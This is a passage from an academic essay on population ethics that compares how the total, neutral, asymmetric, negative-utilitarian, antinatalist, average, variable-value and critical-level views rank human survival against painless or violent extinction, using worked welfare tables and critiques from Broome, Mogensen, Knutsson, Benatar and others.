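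Roberts suggests that this distinction isn't arbitrary, because it fits the familiar judgement that parents needn't have children but must treat well any they have. She also asks the reader to imagine holding a tiny bobcat kitten that needs rescue. Nobody thinks it would be all right to abandon the kitten and make up for this by bringing one happy kitten, or twenty, into existence.

The kitten example is persuasive about compensation, but less so about the claim Roberts needs, that lives nobody lives have no weight at all. Someone could hold that no number of new kittens makes up for abandoning this one, and also that a world with twenty extra happy kittens is slightly better if nothing else differs. Roberts can fairly say that McMahan hasn't ruled out her thesis. His explanation is therefore incomplete, but this doesn't show that extinction would be no loss.

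### The miserable child and the distant planet

McMahan gives two arguments that would rule out the thesis if they worked. Both start from the procreation asymmetry, the view that adding a miserable life makes an outcome worse but adding a happy life doesn't make it better.

One argument against the neutral view is what Roberts calls the parity argument. Nearly everyone agrees that the prospect of a miserable life is a strong reason not to create a child. The child's welfare provides this reason even though the child will never exist if we act on it. By parity, a happy child's welfare should be a reason to create it. In an earlier paper, *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, McMahan complained that anyone who resists this step relies on an ad hoc claim about how the good and bad parts of a life have value.

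Roberts replies that a loss counts against a world only if the person who suffers it exists in that world. The miserable child's loss therefore counts, but the happy child's does not, because it occurs only in the world where that child never exists. This blocks the argument, but it assumes that never existing would be better for the miserable child, and McMahan rejects all such comparisons. Roberts thinks this disagreement makes little difference.

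The distant-planet argument is harder to answer. Suppose we could populate a faraway planet with an enormous number of people. Most would certainly have good lives, and a much smaller number would have bad ones. Roberts sets their wellbeing levels at 10 and −10. If the bad lives count against the project and the good lives count for nothing, we must leave the planet empty. McMahan thinks we ought to populate it. Roberts agrees only that populating it must be permissible.

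To explain why, Roberts looks at the choice from the position of each possible settler, who has a very high chance of a good life and a small chance of a bad one. A parent faces a similar choice if their child will have a welfare level of zero without treatment. The treatment will probably improve the child's life greatly, but it carries a small risk of lowering the child's welfare below zero. The parent is permitted to take that gamble, even if it turns out badly. Roberts argues that we may likewise populate the planet because the gamble is a good one for each settler, not because the happiness of some makes up for the misery of others.

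Her answer covers only the choice. She accepts that the populated planet is a worse *outcome* than the empty one, since it contains people who would have been better off never existing, and nobody on the empty planet has lost anything. She derives this from a principle that also applies to painless extinction. Suppose everyone in a smaller population also exists in a larger one. If the larger outcome is worse for someone in it, and the smaller outcome is worse for nobody in it, then the larger outcome is worse. SURVIVAL and LAST GENERATION meet these conditions. The living are one unit worse off in SURVIVAL, so by her principle it is the worse outcome, even if all of the trillion later people flourish.

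### Could a weak reason be enough?

McMahan no longer thinks we have as strong a reason to create people as to help them. In his 2024 paper, he ranks four reasons from strongest to weakest: the reason not to harm an existing person, the reason not to create a life containing an equal harm, the reason to benefit an existing person, and the reason to create a life containing an equal benefit.

This leads to a dilemma, which Roberts quotes from the end of his extinction paper. If the reason to create happy people is weak, the reason to prevent extinction is weaker than many people believe. If it is strong, couples have a duty to have children far more often than most people accept.

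A numerical example makes the dilemma look less severe. Suppose a unit of welfare in a newly created life counts 1/375 as much as a unit for someone already alive. A couple considering a child with a lifetime welfare of 60 units then have a reason worth 0.16 of a unit, which almost any inconvenience to them would outweigh. But the lost welfare of the trillion people who never exist in SUDDEN DEATH counts for 160 billion units, as much as the loss to everyone who dies. If such reasons add up across people, they can double the badness of extinction even though each is too weak to require anything of a couple.

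Roberts would object to adding up welfare this way. At that weight, creating 375 happy children makes up for depriving one existing child of an equally large amount of welfare. She complains that people who give unlived lives less weight seldom say how much less.

### Broome's objection

Broome thinks the neutral view fails for a different reason: it can't fit into any coherent ranking of outcomes. Mogensen gives the argument in figures, for a tiny world that contains Afryea and possibly also Beom-seok. The following table combines his examples:

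| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | never exists |
| B | 5 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 6 |
| D | 5 | 1 |
| E | 4 | 4 |
| F | 6 | 1 |

Suppose "neutral" means "equally good". B and C are each A with a happy person added, so both are exactly as good as A, and therefore as good as each other. But C is better than B for Beom-seok and no worse for Afryea, so C must be better than B, which is a contradiction.

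Broome concludes that if adding a person at a neutral level of welfare leaves the world exactly as good as before, at most one level can be neutral. Adding anyone above that level makes the world better, and adding anyone below it makes the world worse. Defenders of critical-level views accept this. The original intuition was much broader, since people feel neutral about adding a person at welfare level 5 and also about adding one at level 6. Broome therefore speaks of a neutral *range*, which may or may not have an upper limit.

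A defender can keep the range by denying that B and C are each exactly as good as A. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between looking after his mother and joining the Free French Forces. Perhaps neither option was better, but they weren't equally good either, because the values at stake were too different to weigh precisely. If adding Beom-seok is like that, the contradiction disappears, because C can be better than B even though neither is better or worse than A.

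D is A with a happy person added, so D is not worse than A. E is better than D, because the same two people exist in both and E has more total welfare, equally shared. So E is not worse than A either, since if it were, D would be even worse than A. Yet E differs from A only in that Afryea loses a unit, which is bad, and Beom-seok exists, which is supposed to be neutral but has somehow offset her loss.

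Neutrality can cancel out good changes in the same way. B is better than F but not better than A, so F can't be better than A. But F differs from A only in giving Afryea an extra unit and adding Beom-seok at 1. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy because it can cancel out both good things and bad ones.

Whether this greediness is a reason to reject neutrality depends on whether a bad thing plus a neutral thing must add up to a bad thing. Broome thinks it must. Mogensen reports that several philosophers, among them Wlodek Rabinowicz, Johann Frick and Jacob Nebel, would rather give up that principle. Rabinowicz, in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (2009), maintains that neutrality is defensible on the right interpretation. The principle holds if neutral means zero, since subtracting one from zero leaves less than zero. But suppose someone had offered Sartre's student a small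 sum to stay with his mother. Staying would have become slightly better than before, but still not better than going to war. Small gains and losses don't settle comparisons of that kind, and if adding people is one of them, we should expect greediness.

Broome's practical objection still stands despite this defence. People liked the neutral view because it let them ignore changes in population and attend to everything else, but they can't do that if neutrality is greedy. *Climate Change and Population Ethics* cites an estimate that climate change could be causing some 7 million deaths a year by 2100 in a pessimistic scenario. Climate change will also alter how many people are ever born, probably by a large number, since a few extra people now mean extra people in every later generation. That change in population could swallow the badness of all the deaths, making climate change neither good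 nor bad overall, which Broome finds absurd.

### Extinction under greedy neutrality

Broome also notices that many people who feel neutral about population think extinction would be very bad, although extinction is only the most extreme fall in population. Greedy neutrality makes this conflict worse because it can swallow more goodness or badness when the difference in population is larger, and that difference is largest between survival and extinction.

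The same style of argument works on the three outcomes, with the help of three imaginary futures that contain the same people as SURVIVAL:

| Outcome | 8 billion existing people | 1 trillion later people |
|---|---|---|
| SURVIVAL | 50 | 60 |
| LAST GENERATION | 51 | never exist |
| SUDDEN DEATH | 30 | never exist |
| RICH FUTURE | 51 | 61 |
| POOR FUTURE | 51 | 1 |
| LATE RECOVERY | 30 | 70 |

RICH FUTURE is LAST GENERATION with a trillion happy people added, so on the neutral view it is no better than LAST GENERATION. But RICH FUTURE is better for everyone than SURVIVAL, so SURVIVAL can't be better than LAST GENERATION either.

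SURVIVAL can't be worse than LAST GENERATION either. POOR FUTURE is also LAST GENERATION with happy people added, so it is not worse than LAST GENERATION. SURVIVAL is surely better than POOR FUTURE, since a trillion people gain 59 units and 8 billion lose one. So the neutral view, unlike the existing-people-only view, doesn't favour the infertility pill. As in Afryea's case, the extra unit for the living doesn't make the outcome better.

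The result for SUDDEN DEATH is much harder to accept. LATE RECOVERY is SUDDEN DEATH with happy people added, so it is no better than SUDDEN DEATH. Compared with SURVIVAL, it takes 0.16 trillion units from the living and gives 10 trillion to later people, so it is better than SURVIVAL if we rank outcomes with the same population by total welfare. Since LATE RECOVERY is no better than SUDDEN DEATH, SURVIVAL can't be better than SUDDEN DEATH either. The neutral view was meant to explain why extinction is bad by what happens to living people, but on this reading it can't show that killing all of them makes the outcome worse than SURVIVAL. It can still rank SUDDEN DEATH below LAST GENERATION, because those outcomes contain the same people.

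This argument has two weak points. Someone who gives strong priority to the worse off could deny that LATE RECOVERY is better than SURVIVAL. And if the neutral range stops at, say, 55, then people at welfare levels of 60 or 70 improve the world, and survival can be better after all. Anyone who makes this second objection concedes much to the total view.

Other reasons for wanting humanity to continue face the same threat. In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), Frick considers the idea that humanity is valuable in itself, so that sustaining it is a fitting response to that value. Someone who holds the neutral view might use this idea to argue that survival is better than extinction without giving any weight to happy lives as such. But survival also adds a trillion neutral lives, and Mogensen warns that their neutrality could keep survival from being better than extinction, even when every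 consideration that isn't neutral favours it. How great humanity's value would have to be to prevent this depends on the width of the neutral range, which nobody has measured.

Greediness depends on comparing outcomes regardless of which ones anyone could bring about, and some philosophers reject such comparisons. Roberts counts adding a happy person as neutral only if no available outcome is better for that person. A looser version considers only the available outcomes that are morally acceptable. With E available, D is unfair to Beom-seok and so is worse than A, and nothing follows about how E compares with A. Frick now holds a similar view. Mogensen objects that outcomes can also arise without anyone choosing them. Why should E be worse than A when somebody chooses it, but no worse when it comes about by accident? Even if that question has an answer, it won't help someone who wants to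 show that survival is better than extinction, because Roberts's own principle ranks SURVIVAL below LAST GENERATION.

Broome gives up neutrality about outcomes but, like Boonin, leaves room for neutrality about duties. He suggests that perhaps people have no moral responsibility for the size of the population and are free to ignore the good or bad effects of changing it. This would keep most of the appeal of Narveson's slogan. On this view, whoever brought about SUDDEN DEATH would wrong 8 billion people, but a generation that freely chose to be the last would wrong nobody, even if a different choice would have had a much better outcome.

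## Views that count only suffering or miserable lives

On some views, a generation that freely chose to be the last would wrong nobody and would even make the world better, because any long future will include people whose lives are miserable.

The mildest of these views is the procreation asymmetry, which holds that miserable lives count against an outcome but happy ones don't count in its favour. McMahan, who named it in 1981, stated it as a claim about people's reasons for acting. The philosopher Nils Holtug restated it as a claim about the value of outcomes, the version that matters for comparing extinction with survival.

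### Holtug's Problem of Extinction

Holtug, whom Knutsson (2015) quotes, thinks the asymmetry has an unacceptable implication. In Holtug's example, the last few people on Earth can either repopulate it or have no children, and they would be equally happy either way. Among the billions who would follow them, a few would surely be miserable, say one in every 100,000. Under the asymmetry, this misery counts against repopulating the Earth while everyone else's happiness doesn't count in favor of it, so the outcome seems better if humanity dies out.

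Suppose that 1 in 100,000 of the trillion later people in SURVIVAL has a lifetime welfare of −50 instead of 60. That makes 10 million miserable people, with −0.5 billion units between them. On the total view they barely matter. The value of SURVIVAL falls by 1.1 billion units out of 60.4 trillion, or about 0.002 percent. Someone who holds the asymmetry and simply adds up whatever counts gets a different result:

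| Outcome | Existing people | Miserable later people | Happy later people | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SURVIVAL | 400 billion | −0.5 billion | count for nothing | 399.5 billion |
| LAST GENERATION | 408 billion | none | none | 408 billion |
| SUDDEN DEATH | 240 billion | none | none | 240 billion |

LAST GENERATION beats SURVIVAL by 8.5 billion units, and 8 billion of those come from the extra unit that each living person gets from the pill. In Holtug's own version, the living do equally well either way, so the ranking depends only on the miserable people.

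SUDDEN DEATH still comes last. It takes 160 billion units from the living, and matching that loss would take 3.2 billion lives at −50, or 0.32 percent of the later population. But this ranking depends heavily on how many later people there are. If 1 in 100,000 is miserable, the miserable lives outweigh that loss once the future holds more than 320 trillion people. Newberry's Earth-only estimate is below that figure, but the other estimates are far above it. With 10¹⁸ later lives, ten trillion would be miserable, and on simple addition their −500 trillion units would far exceed the harm of killing everyone now alive.

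Knutsson doubts that extinction is a fair test of the asymmetry. Holtug wants to compare outcomes that differ only in welfare, but in one of them the human species ends, along with its languages, traditions and accumulated knowledge. Readers who find that outcome bad may be reacting to those losses. They could keep the asymmetry and conclude that something besides welfare matters, just as a conservationist can want rhinos to survive without believing that every additional happy rhino improves the world.

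Knutsson is developing a complaint made by Christopher Meacham, who proposed a cleaner case. A deity can create one of two worlds, both full of well-off people who will have descendants forever. One world also contains two extra people, one extremely well off and the other with a life that falls just short of being worth living. On Meacham's theory the deity should leave the pair out, and he no longer finds this counterintuitive. Knutsson suggests another test, in which humanity dies out in both outcomes but lasts ten happy generations longer in one. He quotes the Swedish philosopher Lars Bergström, who saw no great difference between 10 more completely happy generations and 100.

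These cases weaken Holtug's objection, though perhaps not as much as Meacham thinks. Meacham's deity gives up one splendid life to avoid one slightly bad one, whereas Holtug's ratio was about 100,000 to 1. Knutsson allows that one could change the deity's choice to match that ratio. It is harder to feel comfortable with a deity who gives up 100,000 wonderful lives to avoid one slightly worse than nothing, and that case doesn't involve extinction.

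### A bad thing plus a neutral thing

Mogensen (2021), in *Do not go gentle*, attacks a different step in Holtug's reasoning. Even if some future lives will be miserable, which is bad, and adding the happy ones is neutral, the combination is bad only if, as Broome thinks, a bad thing plus a neutral thing is always bad. Frick calls this assumption the decomposition principle.

The table above relies on this principle because it counts happy lives as zeros. Broome showed that defenders of the asymmetry can't count them that way, and many accept greedy neutrality instead. So they already have reason to reject the principle Holtug needs, apart from wanting to avoid his conclusion.

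An example due to Tomi Francis, which Mogensen reports, shows this directly:

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALONE | 5 | never exists | never exists |
| MODEST | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| MIXED | 5 | −1 | 5 |

MODEST adds two happy people to ALONE, so under the asymmetry ALONE is not better than MODEST. MIXED seems better than MODEST, since the same three people exist in both and Csaba gains four units while Beom-seok loses two. If ALONE were better than MIXED, it would also be better than MODEST, which the asymmetry rules out. So ALONE is not better than MIXED, even though MIXED only adds one miserable person and one happy person to ALONE.

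The earlier comparison with POOR FUTURE, in which a trillion later people have lives at 1, therefore still holds when SURVIVAL contains 10 million miserable people. Those people are each 51 units worse off in SURVIVAL than in POOR FUTURE, but nearly a trillion others are each 59 units better off. So SURVIVAL is still better than POOR FUTURE and no worse than LAST GENERATION, which means Holtug's conclusion doesn't follow.

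This reply works, but it also allows a great deal of misery. If we rank outcomes that contain the same people by their total welfare, SURVIVAL ranks above POOR FUTURE until about 54 percent of later people are at −50. A future with half a trillion miserable people would therefore still be no worse than LAST GENERATION. Few people who accept the asymmetry will welcome this result, because they usually accept it on the grounds that misery counts.

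They could resist the argument by denying that Csaba's gain makes up for Beom-seok's fall below zero. MIXED would then not be better than MODEST, and the argument would not succeed. But someone who denies this for every possible gain to Csaba is denying that one person's happiness can ever compensate for another's misery, and that denial leads towards much more radical views.

### Negative utilitarianism

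Negative utilitarians give no weight to anyone's happiness. As Mogensen states the view, one outcome is worse than another if it contains more total ill-being, the negative side of welfare. Karl Popper wrote that "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure" and that the aim should be the least avoidable suffering for all, but he later disowned the theory others read into his remarks.

Under the asymmetry, adding a happy life is neutral, even if that life includes the suffering of a broken leg and a divorce. A negative utilitarian counts that suffering against adding the life. She also sees no value in the future happiness of people who are already alive.

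Lifetime welfare can't express this, because a life at 50 might consist of 75 units of happiness and 25 of suffering, or of 50 units of happiness and no suffering at all. The following figures are invented, but they fit the original three outcomes, in which every later person has 60:

| Outcome | Suffering per existing person | Suffering per later person | Total suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURVIVAL | 25 | 20 | 20.2 trillion |
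| LAST GENERATION | 24 | never exist | 0.192 trillion |
| SUDDEN DEATH | 15 | never exist | 0.12 trillion |

SUDDEN DEATH is now the best outcome and SURVIVAL the worst, because SUDDEN DEATH spares the living any future suffering. This exactly reverses the total view's ranking.

In 1958, the philosopher R. N. Smart turned this into the best-known objection to the theory. He imagined a weapon that could kill every human being instantly and painlessly. Everyone will suffer at least a little if they go on living, so a negative utilitarian has to regard their painless deaths as an improvement and whoever used the weapon as "the saviour of mankind". Ingemar Hedenius had raised much the same objection in Swedish three years earlier, against a theory of his own.

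Mogensen points out that Smart's argument isn't strictly valid, because it leaves out animals. The theory favours the end of everything that can suffer, and the end of humanity only as part of that. Smart came close to saying this when he added that his "world-exploder" would be the saviour of the animals too.

Knutsson (2019) discusses an even more awkward case, which he calls Paradise with Suffering. The world has become a paradise but will still contain some suffering, possibly mild and brief. Negative utilitarianism implies that it would be right to kill everyone in it instantly and painlessly.

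### Knutsson's replies

Knutsson finds it appealing to give happiness no moral weight, and he does not deny that the theory has these implications. He argues that traditional utilitarians, who give happiness and suffering equal weight, cannot fairly object to them. In a case he calls Suboptimal Paradise, nobody suffers, but someone can kill everyone and replace them with beings who will have slightly more well-being in total. A traditional utilitarian must say that this would be right. Dale Jamieson described a similar replacement argument in 1984, and Knutsson observes that philosophers have hardly mentioned it since, although they still cite Smart's argument.

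According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson’s “Against Negative Utilitarianism”*, the critic Johan Gustafsson grants that many common objections to negative utilitarianism have counterparts that apply to classical utilitarianism, so he looks for new ones.

Knutsson also thinks that killing to prevent suffering is less objectionable than killing to create happiness. People accept putting down a badly injured animal, or a police officer shooting someone who is about to commit murder, but hardly anyone would accept killing a person to make room for a happier one. This seems right as a general observation about killing, but it does little to justify the killings in Paradise with Suffering, where the victims are neither in agony nor about to hurt anyone, and their deaths might prevent only a few headaches.

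In the actual world there is far more suffering to prevent, and most of those who suffer aren't human. Knutsson reports ratings of the lifetime welfare of American farm animals, on a scale from −10 to 10, by the agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood and the animal welfare expert Sara Shields. Norwood gave beef cattle 6 and Shields gave them 2. Their respective ratings were −8 and −7 for caged laying hens, and 3 and −8 for chickens raised for meat. Knutsson finds Norwood's scores too optimistic and thinks that wild animals generally fare badly as well, since many species have large numbers of offspring, most of which die young. He concludes that the end of all life on Earth would be a much smaller loss than people suppose. The ratings are weak support for that conclusion, since the two experts differ by eleven points on chickens raised for meat, the land animals that people slaughter most.

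Non-human suffering also gives negative utilitarians reasons to want humanity to survive. If only humans died out, more wild animals could live and suffer, and nobody would be left to help them. Even if all sentient life on Earth ended, creatures that suffer might evolve again. Knutsson uses these possibilities to question whether killing everyone would ever minimise suffering in practice.

Knutsson's most radical reply is that there is no positive well-being to lose. When he examines his own experiences carefully, he finds none that he would call better than neutral. A visit to a spa is pleasant compared with his usual discomforts, and he mainly feels relief after a major accomplishment. If everyone is like this, then killing people in paradise deprives them of nothing good. Knutsson recognises that other people describe their experiences differently, and he suspects that the disagreement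 is partly about what to call them. But this gives someone who enjoys her life no reason to change her mind about it.

He concludes only that anyone choosing between the two kinds of utilitarianism shouldn't treat Smart's weapon as decisive. A person who believes in a right not to be killed can reject both theories. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Matti Häyry (2023) tries to avoid the problem by replacing pleasure and pain with a theory of value based on needs, including the need not to suffer, so that the revised theory does not require anyone to end all sentient life.

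Mogensen says that few contemporary philosophers take negative utilitarianism seriously. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of “Why I’m Not a Negative Utilitarian”* lists some academic sympathisers, including Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist, who have described themselves as members of "the negative utilitarian family". But Knutsson counts them among the philosophers who endorse Smart's objection.

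### Benatar's argument that existence is always a harm

Benatar reaches an equally bleak conclusion while accepting that pleasure is good for the people who have it. His argument rests on four judgements, which Lo Sapio (2024) sets out as follows:

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | present, which is bad | absent, which is good |
| Pleasure | present, which is good | absent, which is not bad |

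Benatar argues that never existing is better than existing with regard to pain. He thinks it is no worse with regard to pleasure, because absent pleasure is a drawback only if somebody is deprived of it. Existence therefore has a disadvantage and no compensating advantage, so anyone who comes into existence and ever feels any pain suffers a net harm, however happy they are. Benatar infers that it would be better if there were no more people or other conscious life.

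Benatar's view goes well beyond the asymmetry. If all trillion later people in SURVIVAL have lives at 60, someone who holds the asymmetry sees nothing bad in their existence, but Benatar thinks every one of them has been harmed. Roberts uses "antinatalism" for the claim that extinction is better than long survival even if every additional person would have been happy and made nobody else worse off.

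Mogensen objects that Benatar also relies on the decomposition principle, though within a single life. A Global Priorities Institute summary of the argument uses the example of Davina, whose life would have two phases. In a mild life, her well-being is 1 in both phases, while in a richer life it is 5 in the first and −1 in the second. Benatar says that a life without suffering would be neither a harm nor a benefit, so the mild life is no worse for Davina than never existing.

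The richer life is surely better for her than the mild one, because most people would accept a small pain for much more pleasure. So the richer life can't be worse for her than never existing, even though it contains some pain. To avoid this conclusion, Benatar would have to say that greater happiness at one time never makes it worth suffering at another, which would imply that hardly anyone should train for a marathon.

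Magnusson (2019) thinks that the argument from the four judgements fails, but that Benatar doesn't need it. On this reading, Benatar's separate argument about the quality of life supports his conclusion. Benatar thinks human life is "actually quite awful" (quoted by Knutsson) and that biases make people's assessments of their own lives unreliable. In a survey that Mogensen cites, 83.6 percent of respondents called themselves very happy or quite happy. Benatar would attribute much of this reported happiness to bias.

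If he is right about this, he needs no special theory of population. Suppose the later people in SURVIVAL have lives at −5, though they would rate them at 60. The total for SURVIVAL is then −4.6 trillion, so a total utilitarian also prefers extinction. The dispute becomes one about how badly people can misjudge their own lives. It's easy to believe that they exaggerate somewhat, but much harder to believe that most people who are glad to be alive are wrong to be.

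### Suffering that nothing can outweigh

Someone can think that happiness matters greatly and still doubt that it could ever make up for the worst suffering. Crisp (2021), in *Would extinction be so bad?*, asks the reader to imagine an asteroid that will end all life on Earth unless she deflects it. He thinks people who aren't in great pain tend to see only the good things they would miss. To correct for this, he uses a test from the philosopher C. I. Lewis, who held that judging the value of an outcome requires imagining going through the experiences in it. Crisp says that if God offered him the chance to live through every painful and pleasurable experience that will occur if life continues, he would turn it down.

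Nobody can really imagine that many experiences, so Crisp uses a smaller example. The choice is between not existing and an hour of torture by electric shock followed by some period of pleasure and other goods. He thinks it is "not unreasonable" to hold that no amount of good could counterbalance that hour. If this is correct, it seems best that the asteroid hits.

People who have never been tortured may find this hard to assess. Jacobo Timerman, who survived torture in Argentina, concluded that the pain was impossible to convey. Even people who have suffered can forget what their pain was like, as the writer Harriet Martineau found during a remission of her illness. Crisp takes these accounts as a reason to think people underestimate agony.

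It also makes his claim very hard to test. If a survivor says thirty years later that her life has been well worth living, Crisp can reply that she no longer remembers what the hour was like. A critic can likewise dismiss her saying during the torture that nothing could make up for it, because a person in agony can't reliably judge the next thirty years. It isn't obvious which judgement should prevail.

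Mogensen has examined a similar claim about whole lives, which he follows Ord in calling lexical threshold negative utilitarianism. On this view, some lives contain such terrible suffering that adding one makes the world worse, however many good lives are added with it. If one later person in SURVIVAL had such a life, the other trillion lives could not make up for it.

He described an argument for the view in a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. It relies on two beliefs that many people share, along with some technical assumptions:

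- Enough lives that are slightly worse than nothing can outweigh any number of happy lives.
- No number of slightly bad lives, in which the only bad thing is an occasional irritating buzz, could be worse than a population of people in constant torture.

The first belief implies that, for any number of happy lives, some number of buzzing lives would outweigh them. The second implies that the tortured lives are worse than all those buzzing lives, so they outweigh the happy lives too. No amount of happiness can therefore make up for the torture.

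Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to give up one of these beliefs, and Mogensen thinks both alternatives are hard to accept. Another option is to accept the view but set the threshold at suffering so extreme that nobody will ever experience it. This looks like choosing a threshold for the answer it gives. Someone who agrees with Crisp's example also can't take this option, because people have already inflicted that kind of torture on one another.

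Crisp claims only that extinction might be good, and that the question deserves much more attention.

### Why holders of these views seldom favour causing extinction

Most of these views only rank outcomes, so they don't by themselves imply that anyone should bring extinction about. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen’s “The weight of suffering”* points out that the threshold view compares terrible lives only with good ones and leaves open how terrible lives compare with other bad things, such as killings, rights violations and frustrated desires. Someone can therefore think both that no amount of happiness makes up for extreme agony and that killing 8 billion people would be just as bad as the agony it prevented. SUDDEN DEATH would count as a catastrophe on such a view, while LAST GENERATION might not.

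Many people who hold these views, including Benatar, take roughly this position. Knutsson says in an essay about empty worlds that it is fine to argue that people should stop having children, or that humanity should not spend resources on its own survival, but that nobody should advocate or engage in violence.

A strict negative utilitarian can't give rights any weight of their own, and has to rely on practical reasons against causing human extinction. Humanity might one day abolish suffering in every sentient creature, so its extinction could be a disaster even by negative utilitarian standards. Many negative utilitarians also think it is more important to prevent futures that contain enormous amounts of suffering than to prevent the future altogether. Knutsson adds that people who want to achieve anything have strong reasons to compromise with others and respect their wishes, and almost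 everyone wants to go on living.

Utilitarians often say that people do more good by following ordinary moral rules than by calculating the consequences of each act, and a person who has absorbed those rules would never kill everyone. Knutsson replies that this concerns only how people should think. If killing everyone would minimise suffering, it would still be the right act under the theory, whatever dispositions people ought to have. The same is true of traditional utilitarianism.

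Mogensen, whose argument led to the threshold view, still suspects that extinction would be very bad, although he thinks such arguments should make people less certain of it. He told 80,000 Hours that if the arguments justified any path to extinction, it would perhaps be a voluntary one. Sauchelli (2025), in *Axiological pessimism, procreation and collective responsibility*, argues that if human existence is bad overall because of an evil it causes, people have a collective duty to stop having children, but only if stopping would not produce more of the same evil. Voluntary extinction might well fail that condition if the last generation grew old in misery, with nobody young enough to look after it.

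## Average, variable-value and critical-level views

Some philosophers think that adding a happy life can improve the world, but only if that life is good enough. The standard might be how well everyone else lives, or a fixed level of welfare. These views differ most from the total view about lives that are good but not very good, and a long human future could contain an enormous number of those.

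### The average view

On the average view, one outcome is better than another if the people in it have a higher average lifetime welfare. If n people ever live, the value of the outcome is

Q = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n

Counting only the people in the three outcomes, the average is about 59.9 in SURVIVAL, 51 in LAST GENERATION and 30 in SUDDEN DEATH. On the average view, SURVIVAL is best, but only because later people live better than people do now. If the trillion later people had lives at 45 instead of 60, their lives would still be well worth living, but the average in SURVIVAL would fall to about 45. SURVIVAL would then be worse than LAST GENERATION, though still better than SUDDEN DEATH.

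The number of later people hardly matters. Having a thousand times as many at a welfare of 60 would raise the average by less than 0.1. And if the infertility pill gave everyone now alive a welfare of 60 instead of 51, SURVIVAL would have a slightly lower average no matter how many later people lived at 60, because the people now alive would be at 50.

Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, describe the average view as often discussed but rarely endorsed. One reason is the sadistic conclusion. If 100 people have a welfare level of 51, adding one person in misery at −50 lowers the average to 50, while adding eleven people with good lives at 40 lowers it to 49.9. The average view therefore implies that it would be better to add the miserable person.

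Another objection to the average view is Parfit's case Hell Three, which Mogensen discusses. Most people have lives much worse than nothing because sadistic tyrants make them suffer. The tyrants truthfully announce that if these people have children, the children will suffer slightly less. Having children would then raise the average, so the average view implies that it would be better for the victims to have children than to have none. Most population ethicists find this conclusion extremely implausible, although survey respondents judging concrete cases have often sided with the average view.

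### Variable-value views

A variable-value view multiplies average welfare by a function of population size:

value = Q × f(N)

As the population N grows, f(N) rises more and more slowly towards a ceiling. The view therefore resembles the total view when few people exist and the average view when very many do. The reason for giving f(N) this shape is that an extra person seems to add more value to a world of ten than to a world of 100 billion.

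The view's implications for extinction depend on how soon the curve flattens. Suppose f(N) = N / (N + k), which reaches half its ceiling when the population is k, and consider the gloomier version of SURVIVAL, in which later people have a welfare level of 45. If k is 100 billion, SURVIVAL has a value of 41.0 and LAST GENERATION has a value of 3.8. If k is one billion, the values are 45.0 and 45.3, so extinction is slightly better. It is hard to see what could justify choosing one value of k over the other.

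For large populations, the view also has the same problem with Hell Three. Its defenders can avoid this by giving diminishing value only to good lives and counting every miserable life in full. But as *Population Ethics* explains, a population with many happy people and a few miserable ones could then go from good to bad just by growing in the same proportions, because the total value of the happy lives would approach a limit while the total badness of the miserable ones would grow without limit. A long enough future would then be worse than extinction even if only one person in a million were miserable, which is close to what Holtug found unacceptable in the procreation asymmetry.

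### Critical levels

A critical-level view keeps the addition of the total view but first subtracts a fixed amount from each life. This amount, c, is the critical level, the lifetime welfare a new life must exceed before adding it improves the outcome:

(w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c) = N × (Q − c)

The total view is the special case in which c is zero. The table shows what happens to the three outcomes with a moderate level and a very high one:

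| Outcome | Critical level of 20 | Critical level of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| SURVIVAL | 40.24 trillion | −5.12 trillion |
| LAST GENERATION | 0.248 trillion | −0.112 trillion |
| SUDDEN DEATH | 0.08 trillion | −0.28 trillion |

At a critical level of 20, survival is far better than either extinction, but at 65 it is worse than both, including the one that kills 8 billion people. The ranking reverses once the critical level rises above roughly 60, the welfare of the later people. A level of 65 is extreme, since everyone now alive also falls below it. But even at a level of 20, both extinctions are better than survival if later people have a welfare of 15, although their lives would still be worth living.

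The usual reason for choosing a positive critical level is to avoid the repugnant conclusion. With a level of 20, a life barely worth living, at 0.1, subtracts 19.9 from the sum, so adding more such lives makes the outcome worse. In *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005) prove that the repugnant conclusion follows if every life worth living improves the world, given some modest assumptions (for example, that sharing a total equally is never worse than sharing it unequally). They would rather reject the claim that every such life improves the world than accept the repugnant conclusion.

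A positive critical level also favours long lives over short ones. Mogensen compares one life at welfare 10 with two lives half as long at welfare 5 each. On the total view, these are equally good. With a critical level of 2, the long life counts for 8 and the two short ones together count for 6.

The obvious objection to critical-level views is that they imply that adding a life worth living can make the world worse. If the critical level is 20, this is true of adding someone with a wellbeing level of 15, even if she is glad to be alive and never harms anybody. Blackorby and colleagues reply that people who never exist have no interests, so nobody loses anything when such a life doesn't begin. This addresses the worry that she would miss out, but it doesn't explain why her existence makes things *worse*. Someone who accepts the point about interests could just as well conclude that adding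 her is neutral.

Views with a positive critical level also imply the sadistic conclusion. If the level is 20, adding one person in torment at −80 subtracts 100, while adding twenty-one people at 15 subtracts 105, so it would be better to add the person in torment. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2002), in *Critical-Level Population Principles and the Repugnant Conclusion*, call positive critical levels ethically attractive but concede that no critical-level view avoids both the repugnant conclusion and a strong form of the sadistic one.

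Thornley (2022), in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, raises a different problem, which also applies to the total view. Wherever the critical level lies, two lives that differ only by a gumdrop's worth of pleasure and a hangnail's worth of pain can fall on opposite sides of it. Enough lives of the slightly better kind would be better than any population of wonderful lives, and enough of the slightly worse kind would be worse than any population of awful ones. Suppose the level is 20 and ten trillion people will come after us. Survival is then better than LAST GENERATION if their lives are at 20.1, but worse than even SUDDEN DEATH if their lives are at 19.9.

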